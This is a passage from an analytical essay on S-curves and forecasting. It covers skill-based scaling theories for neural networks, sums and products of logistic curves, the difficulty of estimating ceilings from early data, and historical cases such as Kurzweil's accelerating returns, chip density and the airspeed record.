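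The researchers also tested whether skill frequencies follow the predicted power law. The model-size exponent of 0.083 implies that the frequency of the kth most common skill should fall as k^(−1.083). They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped together those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups looked like skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell as about k^(−1.24), with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the prediction, but also with any model-size exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44.

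Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt learning without deciding in advance which skills to measure. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped together examples whose loss changed at the same time, which separated the positions of the digits. Splitting each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved also revealed when the model learned to carry a digit. They report interpretable groups in English text as well. Their formula places the start of a breakthrough at the moment when change speeds up most. Nearly every curve has such a moment, so the evidence that a breakthrough was abrupt has to come from the curve's shape.

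Later work also questions the assumption that skills are independent. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) first repeated the basic result with 64 parity puzzles. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical puzzle, and the network usually learned more common puzzles first. They then trained a network on 32 puzzles that each combined a part of its own with a part shared with other puzzles. The answer was 0 only if both parts equalled 1. On one puzzle, the network first learned the puzzle's own part, which determines the answer half the time. The loss dropped halfway, stalled until the network learned the shared part, and then dropped again.

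How often each puzzle appeared could change the order in which networks learned them. When Minniti and colleagues presented composed puzzles 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones they were built from, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the composed puzzles appeared five times as often, networks learned most of them without learning the simpler ones first.

There is also evidence that language models learn simpler skills first. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for largely ignoring how skills depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues cite it for the finding, based on successive saved versions of language models, that the models learn component tasks before composite ones. They have not tested their own theory on natural language, as their experiments used parity puzzles and a small transformer that turned numerals into English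 words. They also say that complex skills may develop gradually.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) instead suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel. Nam and colleagues' equations imply something similar for rare skills. With α = 1, the 101st skill reaches its midpoint only 2% later than the 100th. If each skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength, climbing from 10% to 90% takes about 64% as long as reaching the midpoint, so dozens of skills would be partly learned at once.

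*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which shares several authors with the quantization paper, reports that the original model predicts the exponent for network size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative in which the two exponents are equal, but does not claim that this fully describes scaling.

Language-model developers have begun to use the theory. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that training again on the same text adds no new rare skills, and derives from this how the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of distinct text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to explain why a network design that can express more kinds of computation should improve faster with scale. These applications add little evidence that language skills are discrete.

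### Averaging over learners

Averaging over many learners can create or hide an S-curve in the same way as averaging over many skills. For example, 100 people learning to type might each stay at 20 words a minute for weeks and then jump to 40 in a day. If most of the jumps come around week ten, the average rises in a smooth S-curve centered there. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that people typically spend weeks improving from 25 to 35 words a minute, though each person made that improvement in a day. If instead a different person jumps each day for 100 days, the average rises in a straight line that hides the individual plateaus and jumps.

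Experiments on networks have the same problem. In Hutter's program, a single run doesn't produce a smooth curve, because each answer is either right or wrong. When the expected error is 1%, the random variation in a single answer is about ten times as large, so getting a clear estimate of the error at that moment takes many more than 100 runs. Averaging over a long stretch of one run also works, but it smooths out rapid changes.

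The Pythia data had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops in loss for single tokens could be noise. Michaud and colleagues suggested training several models of each size, from different random starting points, and checking whether the average loss falls smoothly. But the average would also be smooth if the individual curves had real drops at different sizes, so the researchers would need to compare those curves as well.

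### When nobody supplies the list

In the parity experiments, the training data determine which skills exist and how often each is useful. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a language model's future abilities by estimating how often a skill would help predict the model's training text. Researchers looking for better training methods can't make a similar estimate, because undiscovered methods don't appear in a dataset where they could be counted.

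No one knows how long the list is either, and a smooth trend can be a poor guide to where it ends. If α = 1 and the list has exactly 1,000 skills, the remaining error after 100 skills is only about 10% lower than it would be with an endless list. After 500 skills, it is about 50% lower. The error falls faster than the power law as the end approaches, and progress stops after the 1,000th skill.

Later skills may also take more examples to learn, although the basic derivation assumes that every skill takes the same number. Minniti and colleagues found that if the number grows as k^δ, the error falls as D^(−α/(1+α+δ)). With α = 1 and δ = 1, a hundred times more data cuts the error by a factor of 4.6, compared with ten when δ = 0.

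In research, something other than a training set would have to determine how valuable each discovery is and how much effort it takes. A field's overall progress could look smooth if it came from many small, separate discoveries, even though each one came suddenly, but if it depended on a few large ones, the steps would stay visible, as they do for the first few skills on the list.

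## When a series of S-curves adds up to steady, faster or stalled growth

Successive technologies can add up to almost any overall path. Suppose each one contributes a logistic curve to a running total:

F(t) = Σ h_j/(1 + exp(−r(t − m_j)))

Here h_j is the height of curve j, meaning the amount it eventually adds, and m_j is its midpoint. The spacing is the time from one midpoint to the next.

### Curves that add

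S-curves of equal height, spaced equally in time, add up to a straight-line trend. If every curve adds 10 points and the midpoints are 10 years apart, the total rises by 10 points a decade. The S-shape makes the rise within each decade uneven, by an amount that depends on how much neighbouring curves overlap. The table shows this for r = 0.5 a year, where each curve takes 8.8 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its height.

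| Years between midpoints | Average gain per year | Slowest | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.25 |

With 20 years between midpoints, progress nearly stops before each new curve. With 5 years, the total looks like a plain straight line.

If each curve is twice as tall as the last and the midpoints stay 10 years apart, the total grows exponentially. After 10 years, each curve's successor has reached the same stage at twice the size, so F(t + 10) = 2F(t). (Strictly, this requires a series with no first or last curve.) With r = 0.5, the growth rate varies between about 5% and 9% a year, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. Doubling the height each time is demanding, because each new technology has to add as much as all the earlier ones put together.

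If the heights stay equal but the spacing halves each time, the first midpoint comes after 10 years, the second 5 years later and the third 2.5 years after that. These intervals add up to 20 years, so infinitely many curves fit into that time and their total goes to infinity. The curves also have to get steeper at the same pace, or infinitely many of them would already be under way at the start. In practice the pattern has to break down before the 20-year mark, because the tenth midpoint comes only a week before it and the twentieth only ten minutes before it.

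Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) note in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* that equations fitted to five centuries of world population go to infinity at a finite date, because the growth rate kept rising until around 1970. Some models of AI research also go to infinity at a finite date.

If each S-curve is steeper than the last but the heights and spacing stay the same, the total still grows at the same average rate, with longer pauses between the steps. Kurzweil's cascade of ever steeper S-curves accelerates only if the curves also come closer together or get taller.

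An endless series can also stall. If each curve is half as tall as the last, the total never passes twice the height of the first. If the heights shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but the first hundred curves add up to only 5.2 times the height of the first.

A finite series of S-curves always ends in a plateau, but the data may show very little sign of it beforehand. With six curves of 10 points each, spaced 10 years apart, the total at the midpoint of the sixth is about 55 and still rising as before. A seventh curve would have added only 0.07 points by that midpoint and 0.8 points five years later. Until about then, an observer could hardly tell from the total whether a seventh curve existed.

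The envelope therefore depends on the heights and spacing of the S-curves. Replacing each curve with a sudden jump at its midpoint would not change the long-run path.

### Curves that multiply

Technologies often multiply each other's effects. If a chip runs twice as fast and a new program needs half as many steps, the job takes a quarter of the time. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the earlier results also hold on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. Technologies that each multiply the total by the same factor, at equal intervals, produce exponential rather than linear growth.

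Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, use a product of S-curves to argue that growth which looks exponential may be about to level off. Their example is the training of language models to reason step by step, which makes a strong model much more capable but would achieve little with a weak one. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a simplified product of k components:

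f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The midpoints are α apart, and α is at least 2. The theorem divides the growth of f into three phases:

- Before time 0, f lies within a factor of five of exp(kx − αk(k+1)/2), so it grows exponentially at rate k.
- Between time 0 and the last midpoint, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
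- After the last midpoint, f stays between 1/4 and 1.

This is easier to see from growth rates, which add when quantities multiply. A single component grows at a rate of 1 − σ, the share of its climb still to come, so the growth rate of f is close to the number of components that haven't yet levelled off. The table gives an example with four components, r = 0.5 a year and midpoints 10 years apart.

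| Period | Components still growing | Total multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the first midpoint | 4 | 7.4 |
| Halfway from first to second | 3 | 4.5 |
| Halfway from second to third | 2 | 2.7 |
| Halfway from third to fourth | 1 | 1.6 |
| Well after the fourth | 0 | 1.0 |

In the middle phase, the growth rate falls steadily until it reaches zero near the last midpoint. Ge and colleagues call this phase "squared exponential growth", which sounds like acceleration, but the squared term has a minus sign.

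The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every future component is growing at full speed from the start. In the four-component example, the last technology reaches its midpoint 30 years after the first, yet it contributes just as much to the initial growth rate. For language models, this would mean that training in reasoning was speeding up progress years before anyone had tried it. The product also cannot represent an absent technology, because a component close to zero makes the whole product close to zero.

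A more realistic component leaves the total unchanged until it arrives:

1 + (M − 1)·σ(r(t − m))

It starts at 1 and ends at M, the factor by which the technology eventually multiplies the total. Ge and colleagues used a component of this kind for reasoning when they fitted a model to AI data, but they switched it on only for AI models with reasoning training. The theorem therefore doesn't describe their fitted model.

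Suppose four technologies arrive 10 years apart, and each multiplies the total by a factor that rises from 1 to 10. Growth averages 26% a year for about 40 years, with no lasting slowdown as each technology saturates, and then stops. If later technologies have larger factors, growth can accelerate before it stops. In the theorem's version, growth slows at every step, so a forecaster gets decades of warning.

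The two versions become similar when the factors are very large. With r = 0.5, a technology that eventually multiplies the total by 10 doubles it about four years before its midpoint, while one that eventually multiplies it by a million doubles it about 28 years before. The theorem's assumption is reasonable only for technologies like the second, which start to matter long before they mature.

Both versions end in a plateau because both have a last component. Ge and colleagues write that a plateau without new breakthroughs is "baked into" their model, and that only knowledge of the field can settle whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They also say that it will take a lot more work to validate the assumption that technologies multiply.

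### A ceiling that moves

In sums and products, each curve runs independently of the others. In the strictly nested form, a larger curve sets the ceiling for the smaller one. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, took Verhulst's equation and let the ceiling itself rise along an S-curve, as people invent and spread technologies that lift the limit:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K(t))

K(t) = K₁ + K₂/(1 + exp(−q(t − m_K)))

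K₁ is the old ceiling and K₂ is the amount the new technologies eventually add to it. The rate q sets how quickly the ceiling rises, and m_K is the midpoint of that rise.

Writing u for 1/N turns the first equation into

du/dt = r(1/K(t) − u)

so 1/N is always closing in on 1/K at rate r. The outcome depends on whether the population can fill new room faster than the ceiling creates it.

Suppose N has settled at a ceiling of 10 and the ceiling jumps to 100. With r = 0.5 a year, N reaches 50 after 4.4 years and 90 after 8.8, tracing a clear second S-curve. If the ceiling instead takes 44 years to make the middle 80% of its rise, N follows about two years behind, so when the ceiling is at 55, N is at about 50. Growth then follows a single smooth S-curve, with no visible plateau between the old limit and the new one. There is also no pause if the ceiling rises before N has come close to it.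 Smooth growth can therefore come from a nested process, though the larger curve would still cap the total at K₁ + K₂.

Perrin Meyer had earlier proposed a simpler bi-logistic model (1994), which adds two logistic curves without linking them. Marchetti and colleagues used it for the populations of England and Japan:

| Country | First curve adds | Second curve adds | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
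| England, 1541–1975 | 5 million | 48 million | Medieval technology, then the industrial revolution |
| Japan | 33 million | 103 million | Isolation, then Western technology from the 1860s |

The midpoints of the English curves are 1540 and 1892. The population data start in 1541, so they cover only the upper half of the first curve, and the lower half is extrapolated. The historical explanation is still plausible, particularly for Japan, where access to technology changed at a definite date.

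But these fits don't show which model is right. Meyer and Ausubel report that the English and Japanese data also appear to support their model with a moving ceiling. The same two histories fit both a plain sum of two curves, which would allow a third curve, and a nested model with a final limit.

The US population was harder to divide into curves. Marchetti and colleagues fitted a series of overlapping logistics, timed to match long cycles of economic expansion, but admitted that "equally good alternative fits exist". They then drew a larger logistic through the midpoints of the smaller ones, giving more weight to curves with higher ceilings. This "superlogistic" had its midpoint around 1940 and approached about 390 million people around 2100. A different set of smaller curves could have produced a different superlogistic.

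### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

Even the ceiling of a single logistic curve is hard to estimate early. If the early exponential growth had continued, the total would now be K·N/(K − N) instead of N. The exponential is therefore too high by a factor of

1/(1 − N/K)

An exponential that matches a logistic curve's early growth overshoots the curve by 11% when the curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, by a third at a quarter, and by a factor of two at the midpoint. If measurements are accurate only to within 10%, data up to a tenth of the ceiling contain almost no information about how high the ceiling is.

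Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that even perfect early data may not help. Growth doesn't have to slow down in the way Verhulst assumed. In one of their examples, it is purely exponential up to half the ceiling and only then begins to slow:

dN/dt = rN·min(1, 2 − 2N/K)

Two such curves with ceilings of 2 and 5 are identical until N reaches 1. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the data before that point would get a definite ceiling, but it would come from the assumption that growth is logistic.

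They also simulated two epidemics that looked the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply. In both, one group made up a tenth of the population and another made up the rest. In the first epidemic, 80% of the larger group was immune. In the second, nobody in the larger group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious instead of one. Any forecast based on the first 18 days of case counts would have been the same for both.

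Early S-curve fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues describe how this happened with COVID-19. In July 2020, Peipei Wang and colleagues forecast a peak in late October and a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote, a little over a year later, the count was at least ten times that total, partly because of further waves of infection, which a forecast based on one S-curve leaves out.

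Oil forecasters have been making the same error for longer. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak many times since, but production has kept increasing. Oil is finite, so these forecasters were right to expect a ceiling, but they predicted the peak too early.

In another test, Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, took five noisy measurements from its first 27%, and estimated the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when the growth rate was given. They conclude that knowing more about the process helps. It probably does, but they also assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The true value is in the middle of that range, so part of the accuracy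 may come from the assumption.

Estimates of the ceiling improve once the data reach the midpoint. For data that cover half the curve and are accurate to within 10%, Modis gives a margin of ±20% on the ceiling. This figure comes from Debecker and Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the measurement error and the share of the curve that the data covered. They reported 90% confidence for the margin, while Modis's later account gives 95%. The margin assumes logistic growth, so it doesn't account for the risk that growth slows in some other way or that a new curve begins.

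This rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster needs a good idea of the ceiling to know that the data cover half the curve. Sandberg and colleagues discuss another rule with the same problem, that forecasts are reliable once growth has passed a third of its ceiling. Both rules work best when the ceiling comes from independent evidence. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains.

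The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the fit. In 2007, Modis compared an S-curve fitted to Microsoft's quarterly revenue with one fitted to its cumulative revenue since the company began. The first implies that quarterly revenue levels off and stays there, while the second implies that it eventually falls toward zero. Modis favoured the second unless Microsoft changed so much that it was effectively a different kind of company. Microsoft's revenue is now several times what it was then, which could count either as a failed forecast or as evidence that the company changed that much.

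### Adding curves until the data fit

Each additional logistic curve adds three parameters: height, midpoint and steepness. With enough curves, a forecaster can closely fit any steadily rising series, including its random bumps. Marchetti and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier population research. When plain logistics stopped fitting, researchers invented increasingly complex generalised versions, until ordinary polynomials would have fitted just as well, and the formulas were still no use for prediction.

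Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) fitted ten formulas to epidemics of sugarcane smut, a fungal disease, in which infections rose in two waves. Four formulas added two simple curves together, and the other six were single equations with four or five parameters. All ten followed the data closely, with high coefficients of determination. A good fit by a sum of two S-curves was therefore no evidence that an epidemic consisted of two separate processes.

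Adding a second curve can also lead researchers to look for a cause. Marchetti and colleagues fitted two curves to the ages at which men in Egypt father children, and suggested that the second came from men who take new wives after becoming prosperous later in life. They also fitted a second curve for Canadian fathers, about a tenth the size of the first, and linked it to divorce. Both explanations may be right, but two curves would fit the data at least as closely as one even if neither were.

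The same caution applies to comparisons between a logistic and an exponential. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* fits both to the cumulative number of papers about large language models and finds that the logistic fits better. But a logistic becomes an exponential as its ceiling goes to infinity, so the best logistic can never fit worse. Its better fit is meaningful only if the improvement is larger than its extra parameter would produce by chance.

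Statisticians use penalties to answer this. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), one of the measures that paper uses, adds two points for every parameter. For an ordinary least-squares fit with n data points and a sum of squared errors S, it is, apart from a constant,

n·ln(S/n) + 2 × (number of parameters)

A lower score is better. Each new curve carries a six-point penalty, so it is worth adding only if it reduces the squared error, S, to at most exp(−6/n) times its previous value, where n is the number of data points. That means a cut of at least 31% with 16 data points, or just under 10% with 60.

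Even this penalty can be too lenient, because the formula treats the errors at different points as independent. The longest dataset in the paper has 60 yearly points between 1950 and 2023, each giving the cumulative number of well-known AI systems up to that year. One unusually productive year raises every later total, so a random burst can look like a new wave, and the 60 totals contain much less information than 60 independent measurements would. The paper also puts the fastest growth of the current wave around 2024, a year after its data end. A curve fitted early in a wave would tend to put it there whether or not growth was about to slow.

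### Testing a forecast on later data

Penalties limit the number of curves, but they can't show that a formula predicts future growth. As with learning curves, that requires testing the formula on data not used in the fit, in this case data from later years. The test should include simpler formulas, such as a straight line and an exponential, because almost any growth formula will do well over a short period. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their fits on the same data used to make them, and that their model had more parameters than the exponential they compared it with.

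Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was tested in this way, and after ten years it was 18% too low. He had already tried to correct for the usual bias toward low ceilings by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. He replied to critics that the error was within the margin he would expect at 95% confidence. That is a fair defence of the method, but a forecast with a margin that wide can't rule out many rival curves.

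Modis also says that his forecasts hold only under "natural circumstances", which he defines as the kinds of event that have already happened during the period covered by the data. A competitor launching a powerful new product counts as natural if competitors have launched such products before, but a nuclear war doesn't. This condition is reasonable as long as the forecaster says in advance which events would cancel the forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster can call any failure an exception after the fact.

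A forecast of successive S-curves is harder to test than a forecast of one. If the later data cover only the end of the current curve, a good prediction shows only that the forecaster estimated one ceiling well. Testing the forecast of the series requires a prediction of roughly when the next curve will begin and how much it will add, and data covering at least one complete transition between curves. If the curves are a decade apart, each transition takes a decade or more to test, and a single success could still be luck.

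## Successive S-curves in the history of technology

The historian Henry Adams forecast as early as 1904 that technology would accelerate. He started from the rate at which coal production was doubling, and called the pattern a "Law of Acceleration". According to *Making AI Inevitable*, he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His law treated technology as a single process and did not account for individual inventions reaching their limits.

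Richard Foster, a management consultant, described the limits of technologies in 1986 with his technology S-curve, which plots a technology's performance against the total effort put into improving it. Early effort achieves little, because researchers are still learning and many of their experiments fail. Gains then come faster until the technology nears its limits, when each further improvement takes more effort. Performance can still rise steadily from year to year at that stage if effort keeps growing. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, credit Foster and the business scholar Clayton Christensen with the idea of linked S-curves, in which a new technology takes over from an old one.

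### Kurzweil's premises

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, combined the S-curve of the single technology with an acceleration like the one Adams had proposed. He called each basic approach a paradigm, and his argument needs five premises:

- A paradigm improves exponentially for a while and then levels off.
- When it nears its limit, a new paradigm takes over.
- Each generation of technology provides better tools for developing the next, and success attracts more money.
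- The time between paradigm shifts halves every decade.
- The process as a whole will not run short of resources this century.

From these, Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. A pace that doubled every decade would give about 15,000 years, but he thought the doubling itself was speeding up.

He supported the argument with a small model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model assumes that

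V = aW and dW/dt = bV

where a and b are constants. Together these give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate g from a starting level N₀. Knowledge now accumulates at bNV, and the solution is

W = W₀·exp((abN₀/g)(exp(gt) − 1))

This is a double exponential, which means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution Kurzweil printed simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.)

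Nothing in these equations levels off, so they contain no S-curves and can't explain why a new paradigm should be ready when the old one fails. They also assume that a given amount of computing produces the same amount of new knowledge however much people have already discovered.

### From relays to chips

Computing is Kurzweil's best example. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. They belong to five paradigms. The first was electromechanical calculators, such as the machines that processed the 1890 US census. Next came relay computers, which switched electric currents with small magnets. Vacuum tubes then did the same job without moving parts, and transistors did it inside a solid piece of material. Finally, integrated circuits, or chips, put many transistors on one piece.

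Computing power per dollar kept growing through all four changes of technology, and the growth got faster. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time Kurzweil wrote. Growth may have continued partly because relays, valves and transistors are all switches. Engineers could put a better switch into a machine that already had buyers, without finding a new use for it.

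This is good evidence that a series of technologies can outlast its members. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because 49 machines across five paradigms is only about ten per paradigm, too few to show that each paradigm followed an S-curve.

Kurzweil's dates also contradict the premise that paradigm shifts come twice as fast every decade. He put the transistor at around 1947 and the integrated circuit at around 1958, eleven years later. He expected transistors on chips to keep shrinking until as late as 2019, about 60 years after the integrated circuit. A defender could count each new way of making chips as a separate paradigm, but then the length of a paradigm depends on how one chooses to define it.

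According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2005), Kurzweil argued in a 2005 talk that growth does not slow because "new paradigms always arise to keep up the pace". Kurzweil chose computing as an example because its growth had continued, so the history of computing can't show that new paradigms always arise.

### Chip density in six waves

Burg and Ausubel looked for S-curves within the era of chips. They estimated that the number of transistors on a chip, the subject of Moore's law, doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. But manufacturers were also making chips bigger, so Burg and Ausubel counted transistors per square millimetre instead. They used the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, taking early chips from Fairchild and later ones from Intel.

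Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. Two exponentials with these rates scored −26 on a version of the Akaike criterion, where lower is better. A sum of two logistic curves scored −40, and a sum of six scored −46. The table gives the six waves, with densities converted from logarithms.

| Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling, transistors per mm² | Multiple of previous ceiling |
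|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 18 | |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 350 | 19 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 million | 13 |

(Burg and Ausubel print the logarithm of the last ceiling as 9.95 but give its range as 6.9 to 7.0, so the table uses 6.95.)

If the waves are real, they multiplied density by similar factors at similar intervals, which adds up to ordinary exponential growth. The gaps between midpoints were 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years and show no sign of halving every decade. However, Kurzweil measured speed per dollar, which also improves with better circuit design, so its growth could have accelerated even if density's did not.

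The method may have helped create the waves. Burg and Ausubel's program searched for a burst of growth followed by at least four nearly flat years, and they used the results as starting values for the fit. They argue that taking some values directly from the data reduces the risk of overfitting. But a search for steps in a noisy series will tend to find some, and six logistic curves have 18 adjustable parameters. The density of the year's densest chip would probably also rise in steps even if engineers learned steadily, because a new manufacturing process raises it all at once.

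They tentatively link several waves to inventions. The third wave began around the time Intel introduced silicon gates, and the sixth may have come from printing circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers. These links are plausible, but two curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008, also fit the data, so the number of paradigms is uncertain.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a model called Step And Wait and compared it with Moore's law, the Gompertz curve and other formulas. The name also fits the waves Burg and Ausubel described, in which transistor density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for three or more. If technologies often improve like this, a few years of little improvement are weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling.

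Burg and Ausubel also drew a larger logistic curve through the midpoints of the six waves, much as Ausubel and his colleagues had done for the US population. It levels off after one or possibly two more waves. They acknowledge that this is a speculative leap, and the curve is fitted to only six points.

### Simple laws that forecast cost

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested forecasting formulas on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, memory chips and solar power, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They repeatedly fitted each formula to the data before a given year and judged it by how well it predicted what happened next.

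None of the six formulas was an S-curve. The three simplest were:

- **Moore's law**, in a general form: cost falls by the same percentage every year.
- **Wright's law**, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936: cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles.
- **Goddard's law**: cost falls by the same percentage each time annual production doubles.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods, which suggests that producers learn from experience as well as benefiting from large factories. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The six-wave model, which has 18 parameters, may have the same problem, and it has not been tested in a similar way.

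Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the laws of Moore and Wright might perform almost equally well. Suppose cost falls as exp(−mt) while cumulative production grows as exp(gt). Eliminating t gives

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues found that production had in fact grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology in their data.

Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose production doubles every three years and cost falls by 10% a year. Each doubling of cumulative production then cuts cost by 27%. If the market fills up and annual production becomes constant, the next doubling of cumulative production takes 4.3 years, the one after that 8.7, and the third 17. Under Wright's law, each doubling still cuts cost by 27%, so cost falls more and more slowly, whereas under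 Moore's law it keeps falling by 10% a year. If Wright's law holds, a technology's progress can therefore level off because its market is full, long before it reaches physical limits.

The database had too few cases of this kind to show which law is right. Nagy and colleagues didn't test any S-curves, so the study also can't show that S-curves forecast worse. It does show that formulas with no ceiling can forecast usefully for a decade or two, though their errors grow over time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

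Earlier work by some of the same researchers found faster-than-exponential improvement in information technologies over long periods. This finding supports Kurzweil's claim that computing accelerated, but not his explanation for it.

### What it costs to keep going

Kurzweil's model treats new knowledge as equally easy to find at every stage. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. *Making AI Inevitable* reports their estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years overall, with declines in computer chips, farming and cancer research.

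At that rate, a field has to double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by about 5.5% a year, to keep improving at the same pace. Over 52 years, the effort grows sixteenfold. In Kurzweil's equations, rising spending makes progress accelerate, but if research productivity is falling this fast, the first 5.5% of annual growth in effort only prevents a slowdown.

If research effort stops growing, the effect on progress depends on why research gets harder. For example, a technology might double its performance every two years while research productivity halves every 13 years, or once every 6.5 doublings. If the difficulty depends on how far the technology has advanced, freezing effort would result in about 5 doublings over the next 13 years instead of 6.5, and about 12 over the next 52 years instead of 26. Progress would slow a great deal but never reach a ceiling.

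If research instead became harder simply as time passed, the same freeze would lead to a Gompertz curve, with a ceiling after about nine more doublings. The two cases would be hard to tell apart on a graph of the first few years.

Some series of S-curves have lasted a very long time. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009) says the power-to-weight ratio of engines has improved exponentially for 300 years. But it also warns that a new paradigm takes search and experiment, and may require breaking up ways of working that used to be efficient.

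The same essay points out that the slowest component can hold back a system. Processors, memory and disks have improved at different rates. If a computer spends 90% of its time calculating and 10% waiting for memory, a processor ten times as fast makes the job only 5.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast processor would make it only ten times as fast. Kurzweil multiplies the gains from separate technologies, which leaves out this kind of bottleneck.

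In the chip industry, sales paid for increasingly expensive research. Burg and Ausubel think the flat years between waves made economic sense because they gave companies time to earn back their investments. Denser chips may also have created new markets, whose revenue could pay for the next wave.

### Why the airspeed record stopped

Aircraft also went through a series of paradigms, until the money ran out. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* counts three or four generations of engine behind the airspeed record, from propellers to ramjets. A ramjet needs no spinning compressor because the aircraft's speed compresses the incoming air. An American SR-71 spy plane set the current record of about 3,500 km/h in 1976, using engines that worked partly as ramjets at top speed.

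Part of the difficulty was physical, because air that comes to a stop against a moving aircraft heats up roughly in proportion to the square of the aircraft's speed. At high altitude, the air reaches about 400°C at 3,500 km/h and about 1,600°C at twice that speed, which is hot enough to melt steel. A faster aircraft needs different materials and a way to get rid of the heat, as well as a better engine.

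But people had already flown faster. In 1967 the X-15, an experimental rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached about 7,270 km/h. Its engine ran for only a minute or two per flight, and it was no use for carrying passengers or freight. The rocket plane was in a sense a successor to the jet, but it had hardly any customers.

Each doubling of speed also saves a traveller less time than the last. A 6,000 km journey takes 6 hours 40 minutes at 900 km/h. Doubling the speed saves 3 hours 20 minutes, doubling it again saves 1 hour 40 minutes, and a third doubling saves only 50 minutes, while the engineering gets harder each time. By contrast, as computing got cheaper, its market kept expanding, from governments to offices and then to homes and pocket devices.

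Kurzweil wrote that his law applies to all of technology, but the airspeed record is a clear counterexample. A narrower version could still hold for computing, where a new paradigm could take over as long as someone expected to profit from developing it. He expected human ingenuity and changing market conditions to keep innovation going, and called the resources behind it "relatively unbounded". In aircraft, ingenuity produced the X-15, but too few people were willing to pay for a successor.

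### Calling the top too early

Forecasters who expect growth to level off are often right that it will but wrong about when. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives solar power as an example, using a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual installations with successive forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the annual report of the International Energy Agency. Year after year, the agency forecast that new installations would level off or fall slightly, but they kept growing.

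A forecast of constant yearly installations implies that total capacity is at the midpoint of its S-curve, where it rises fastest. The forecasts therefore kept placing the midpoint in the present, much as early logistic fits tend to do. If installations grow by 25% a year, a forecast that holds them constant misses about half of the capacity added over the next five years.

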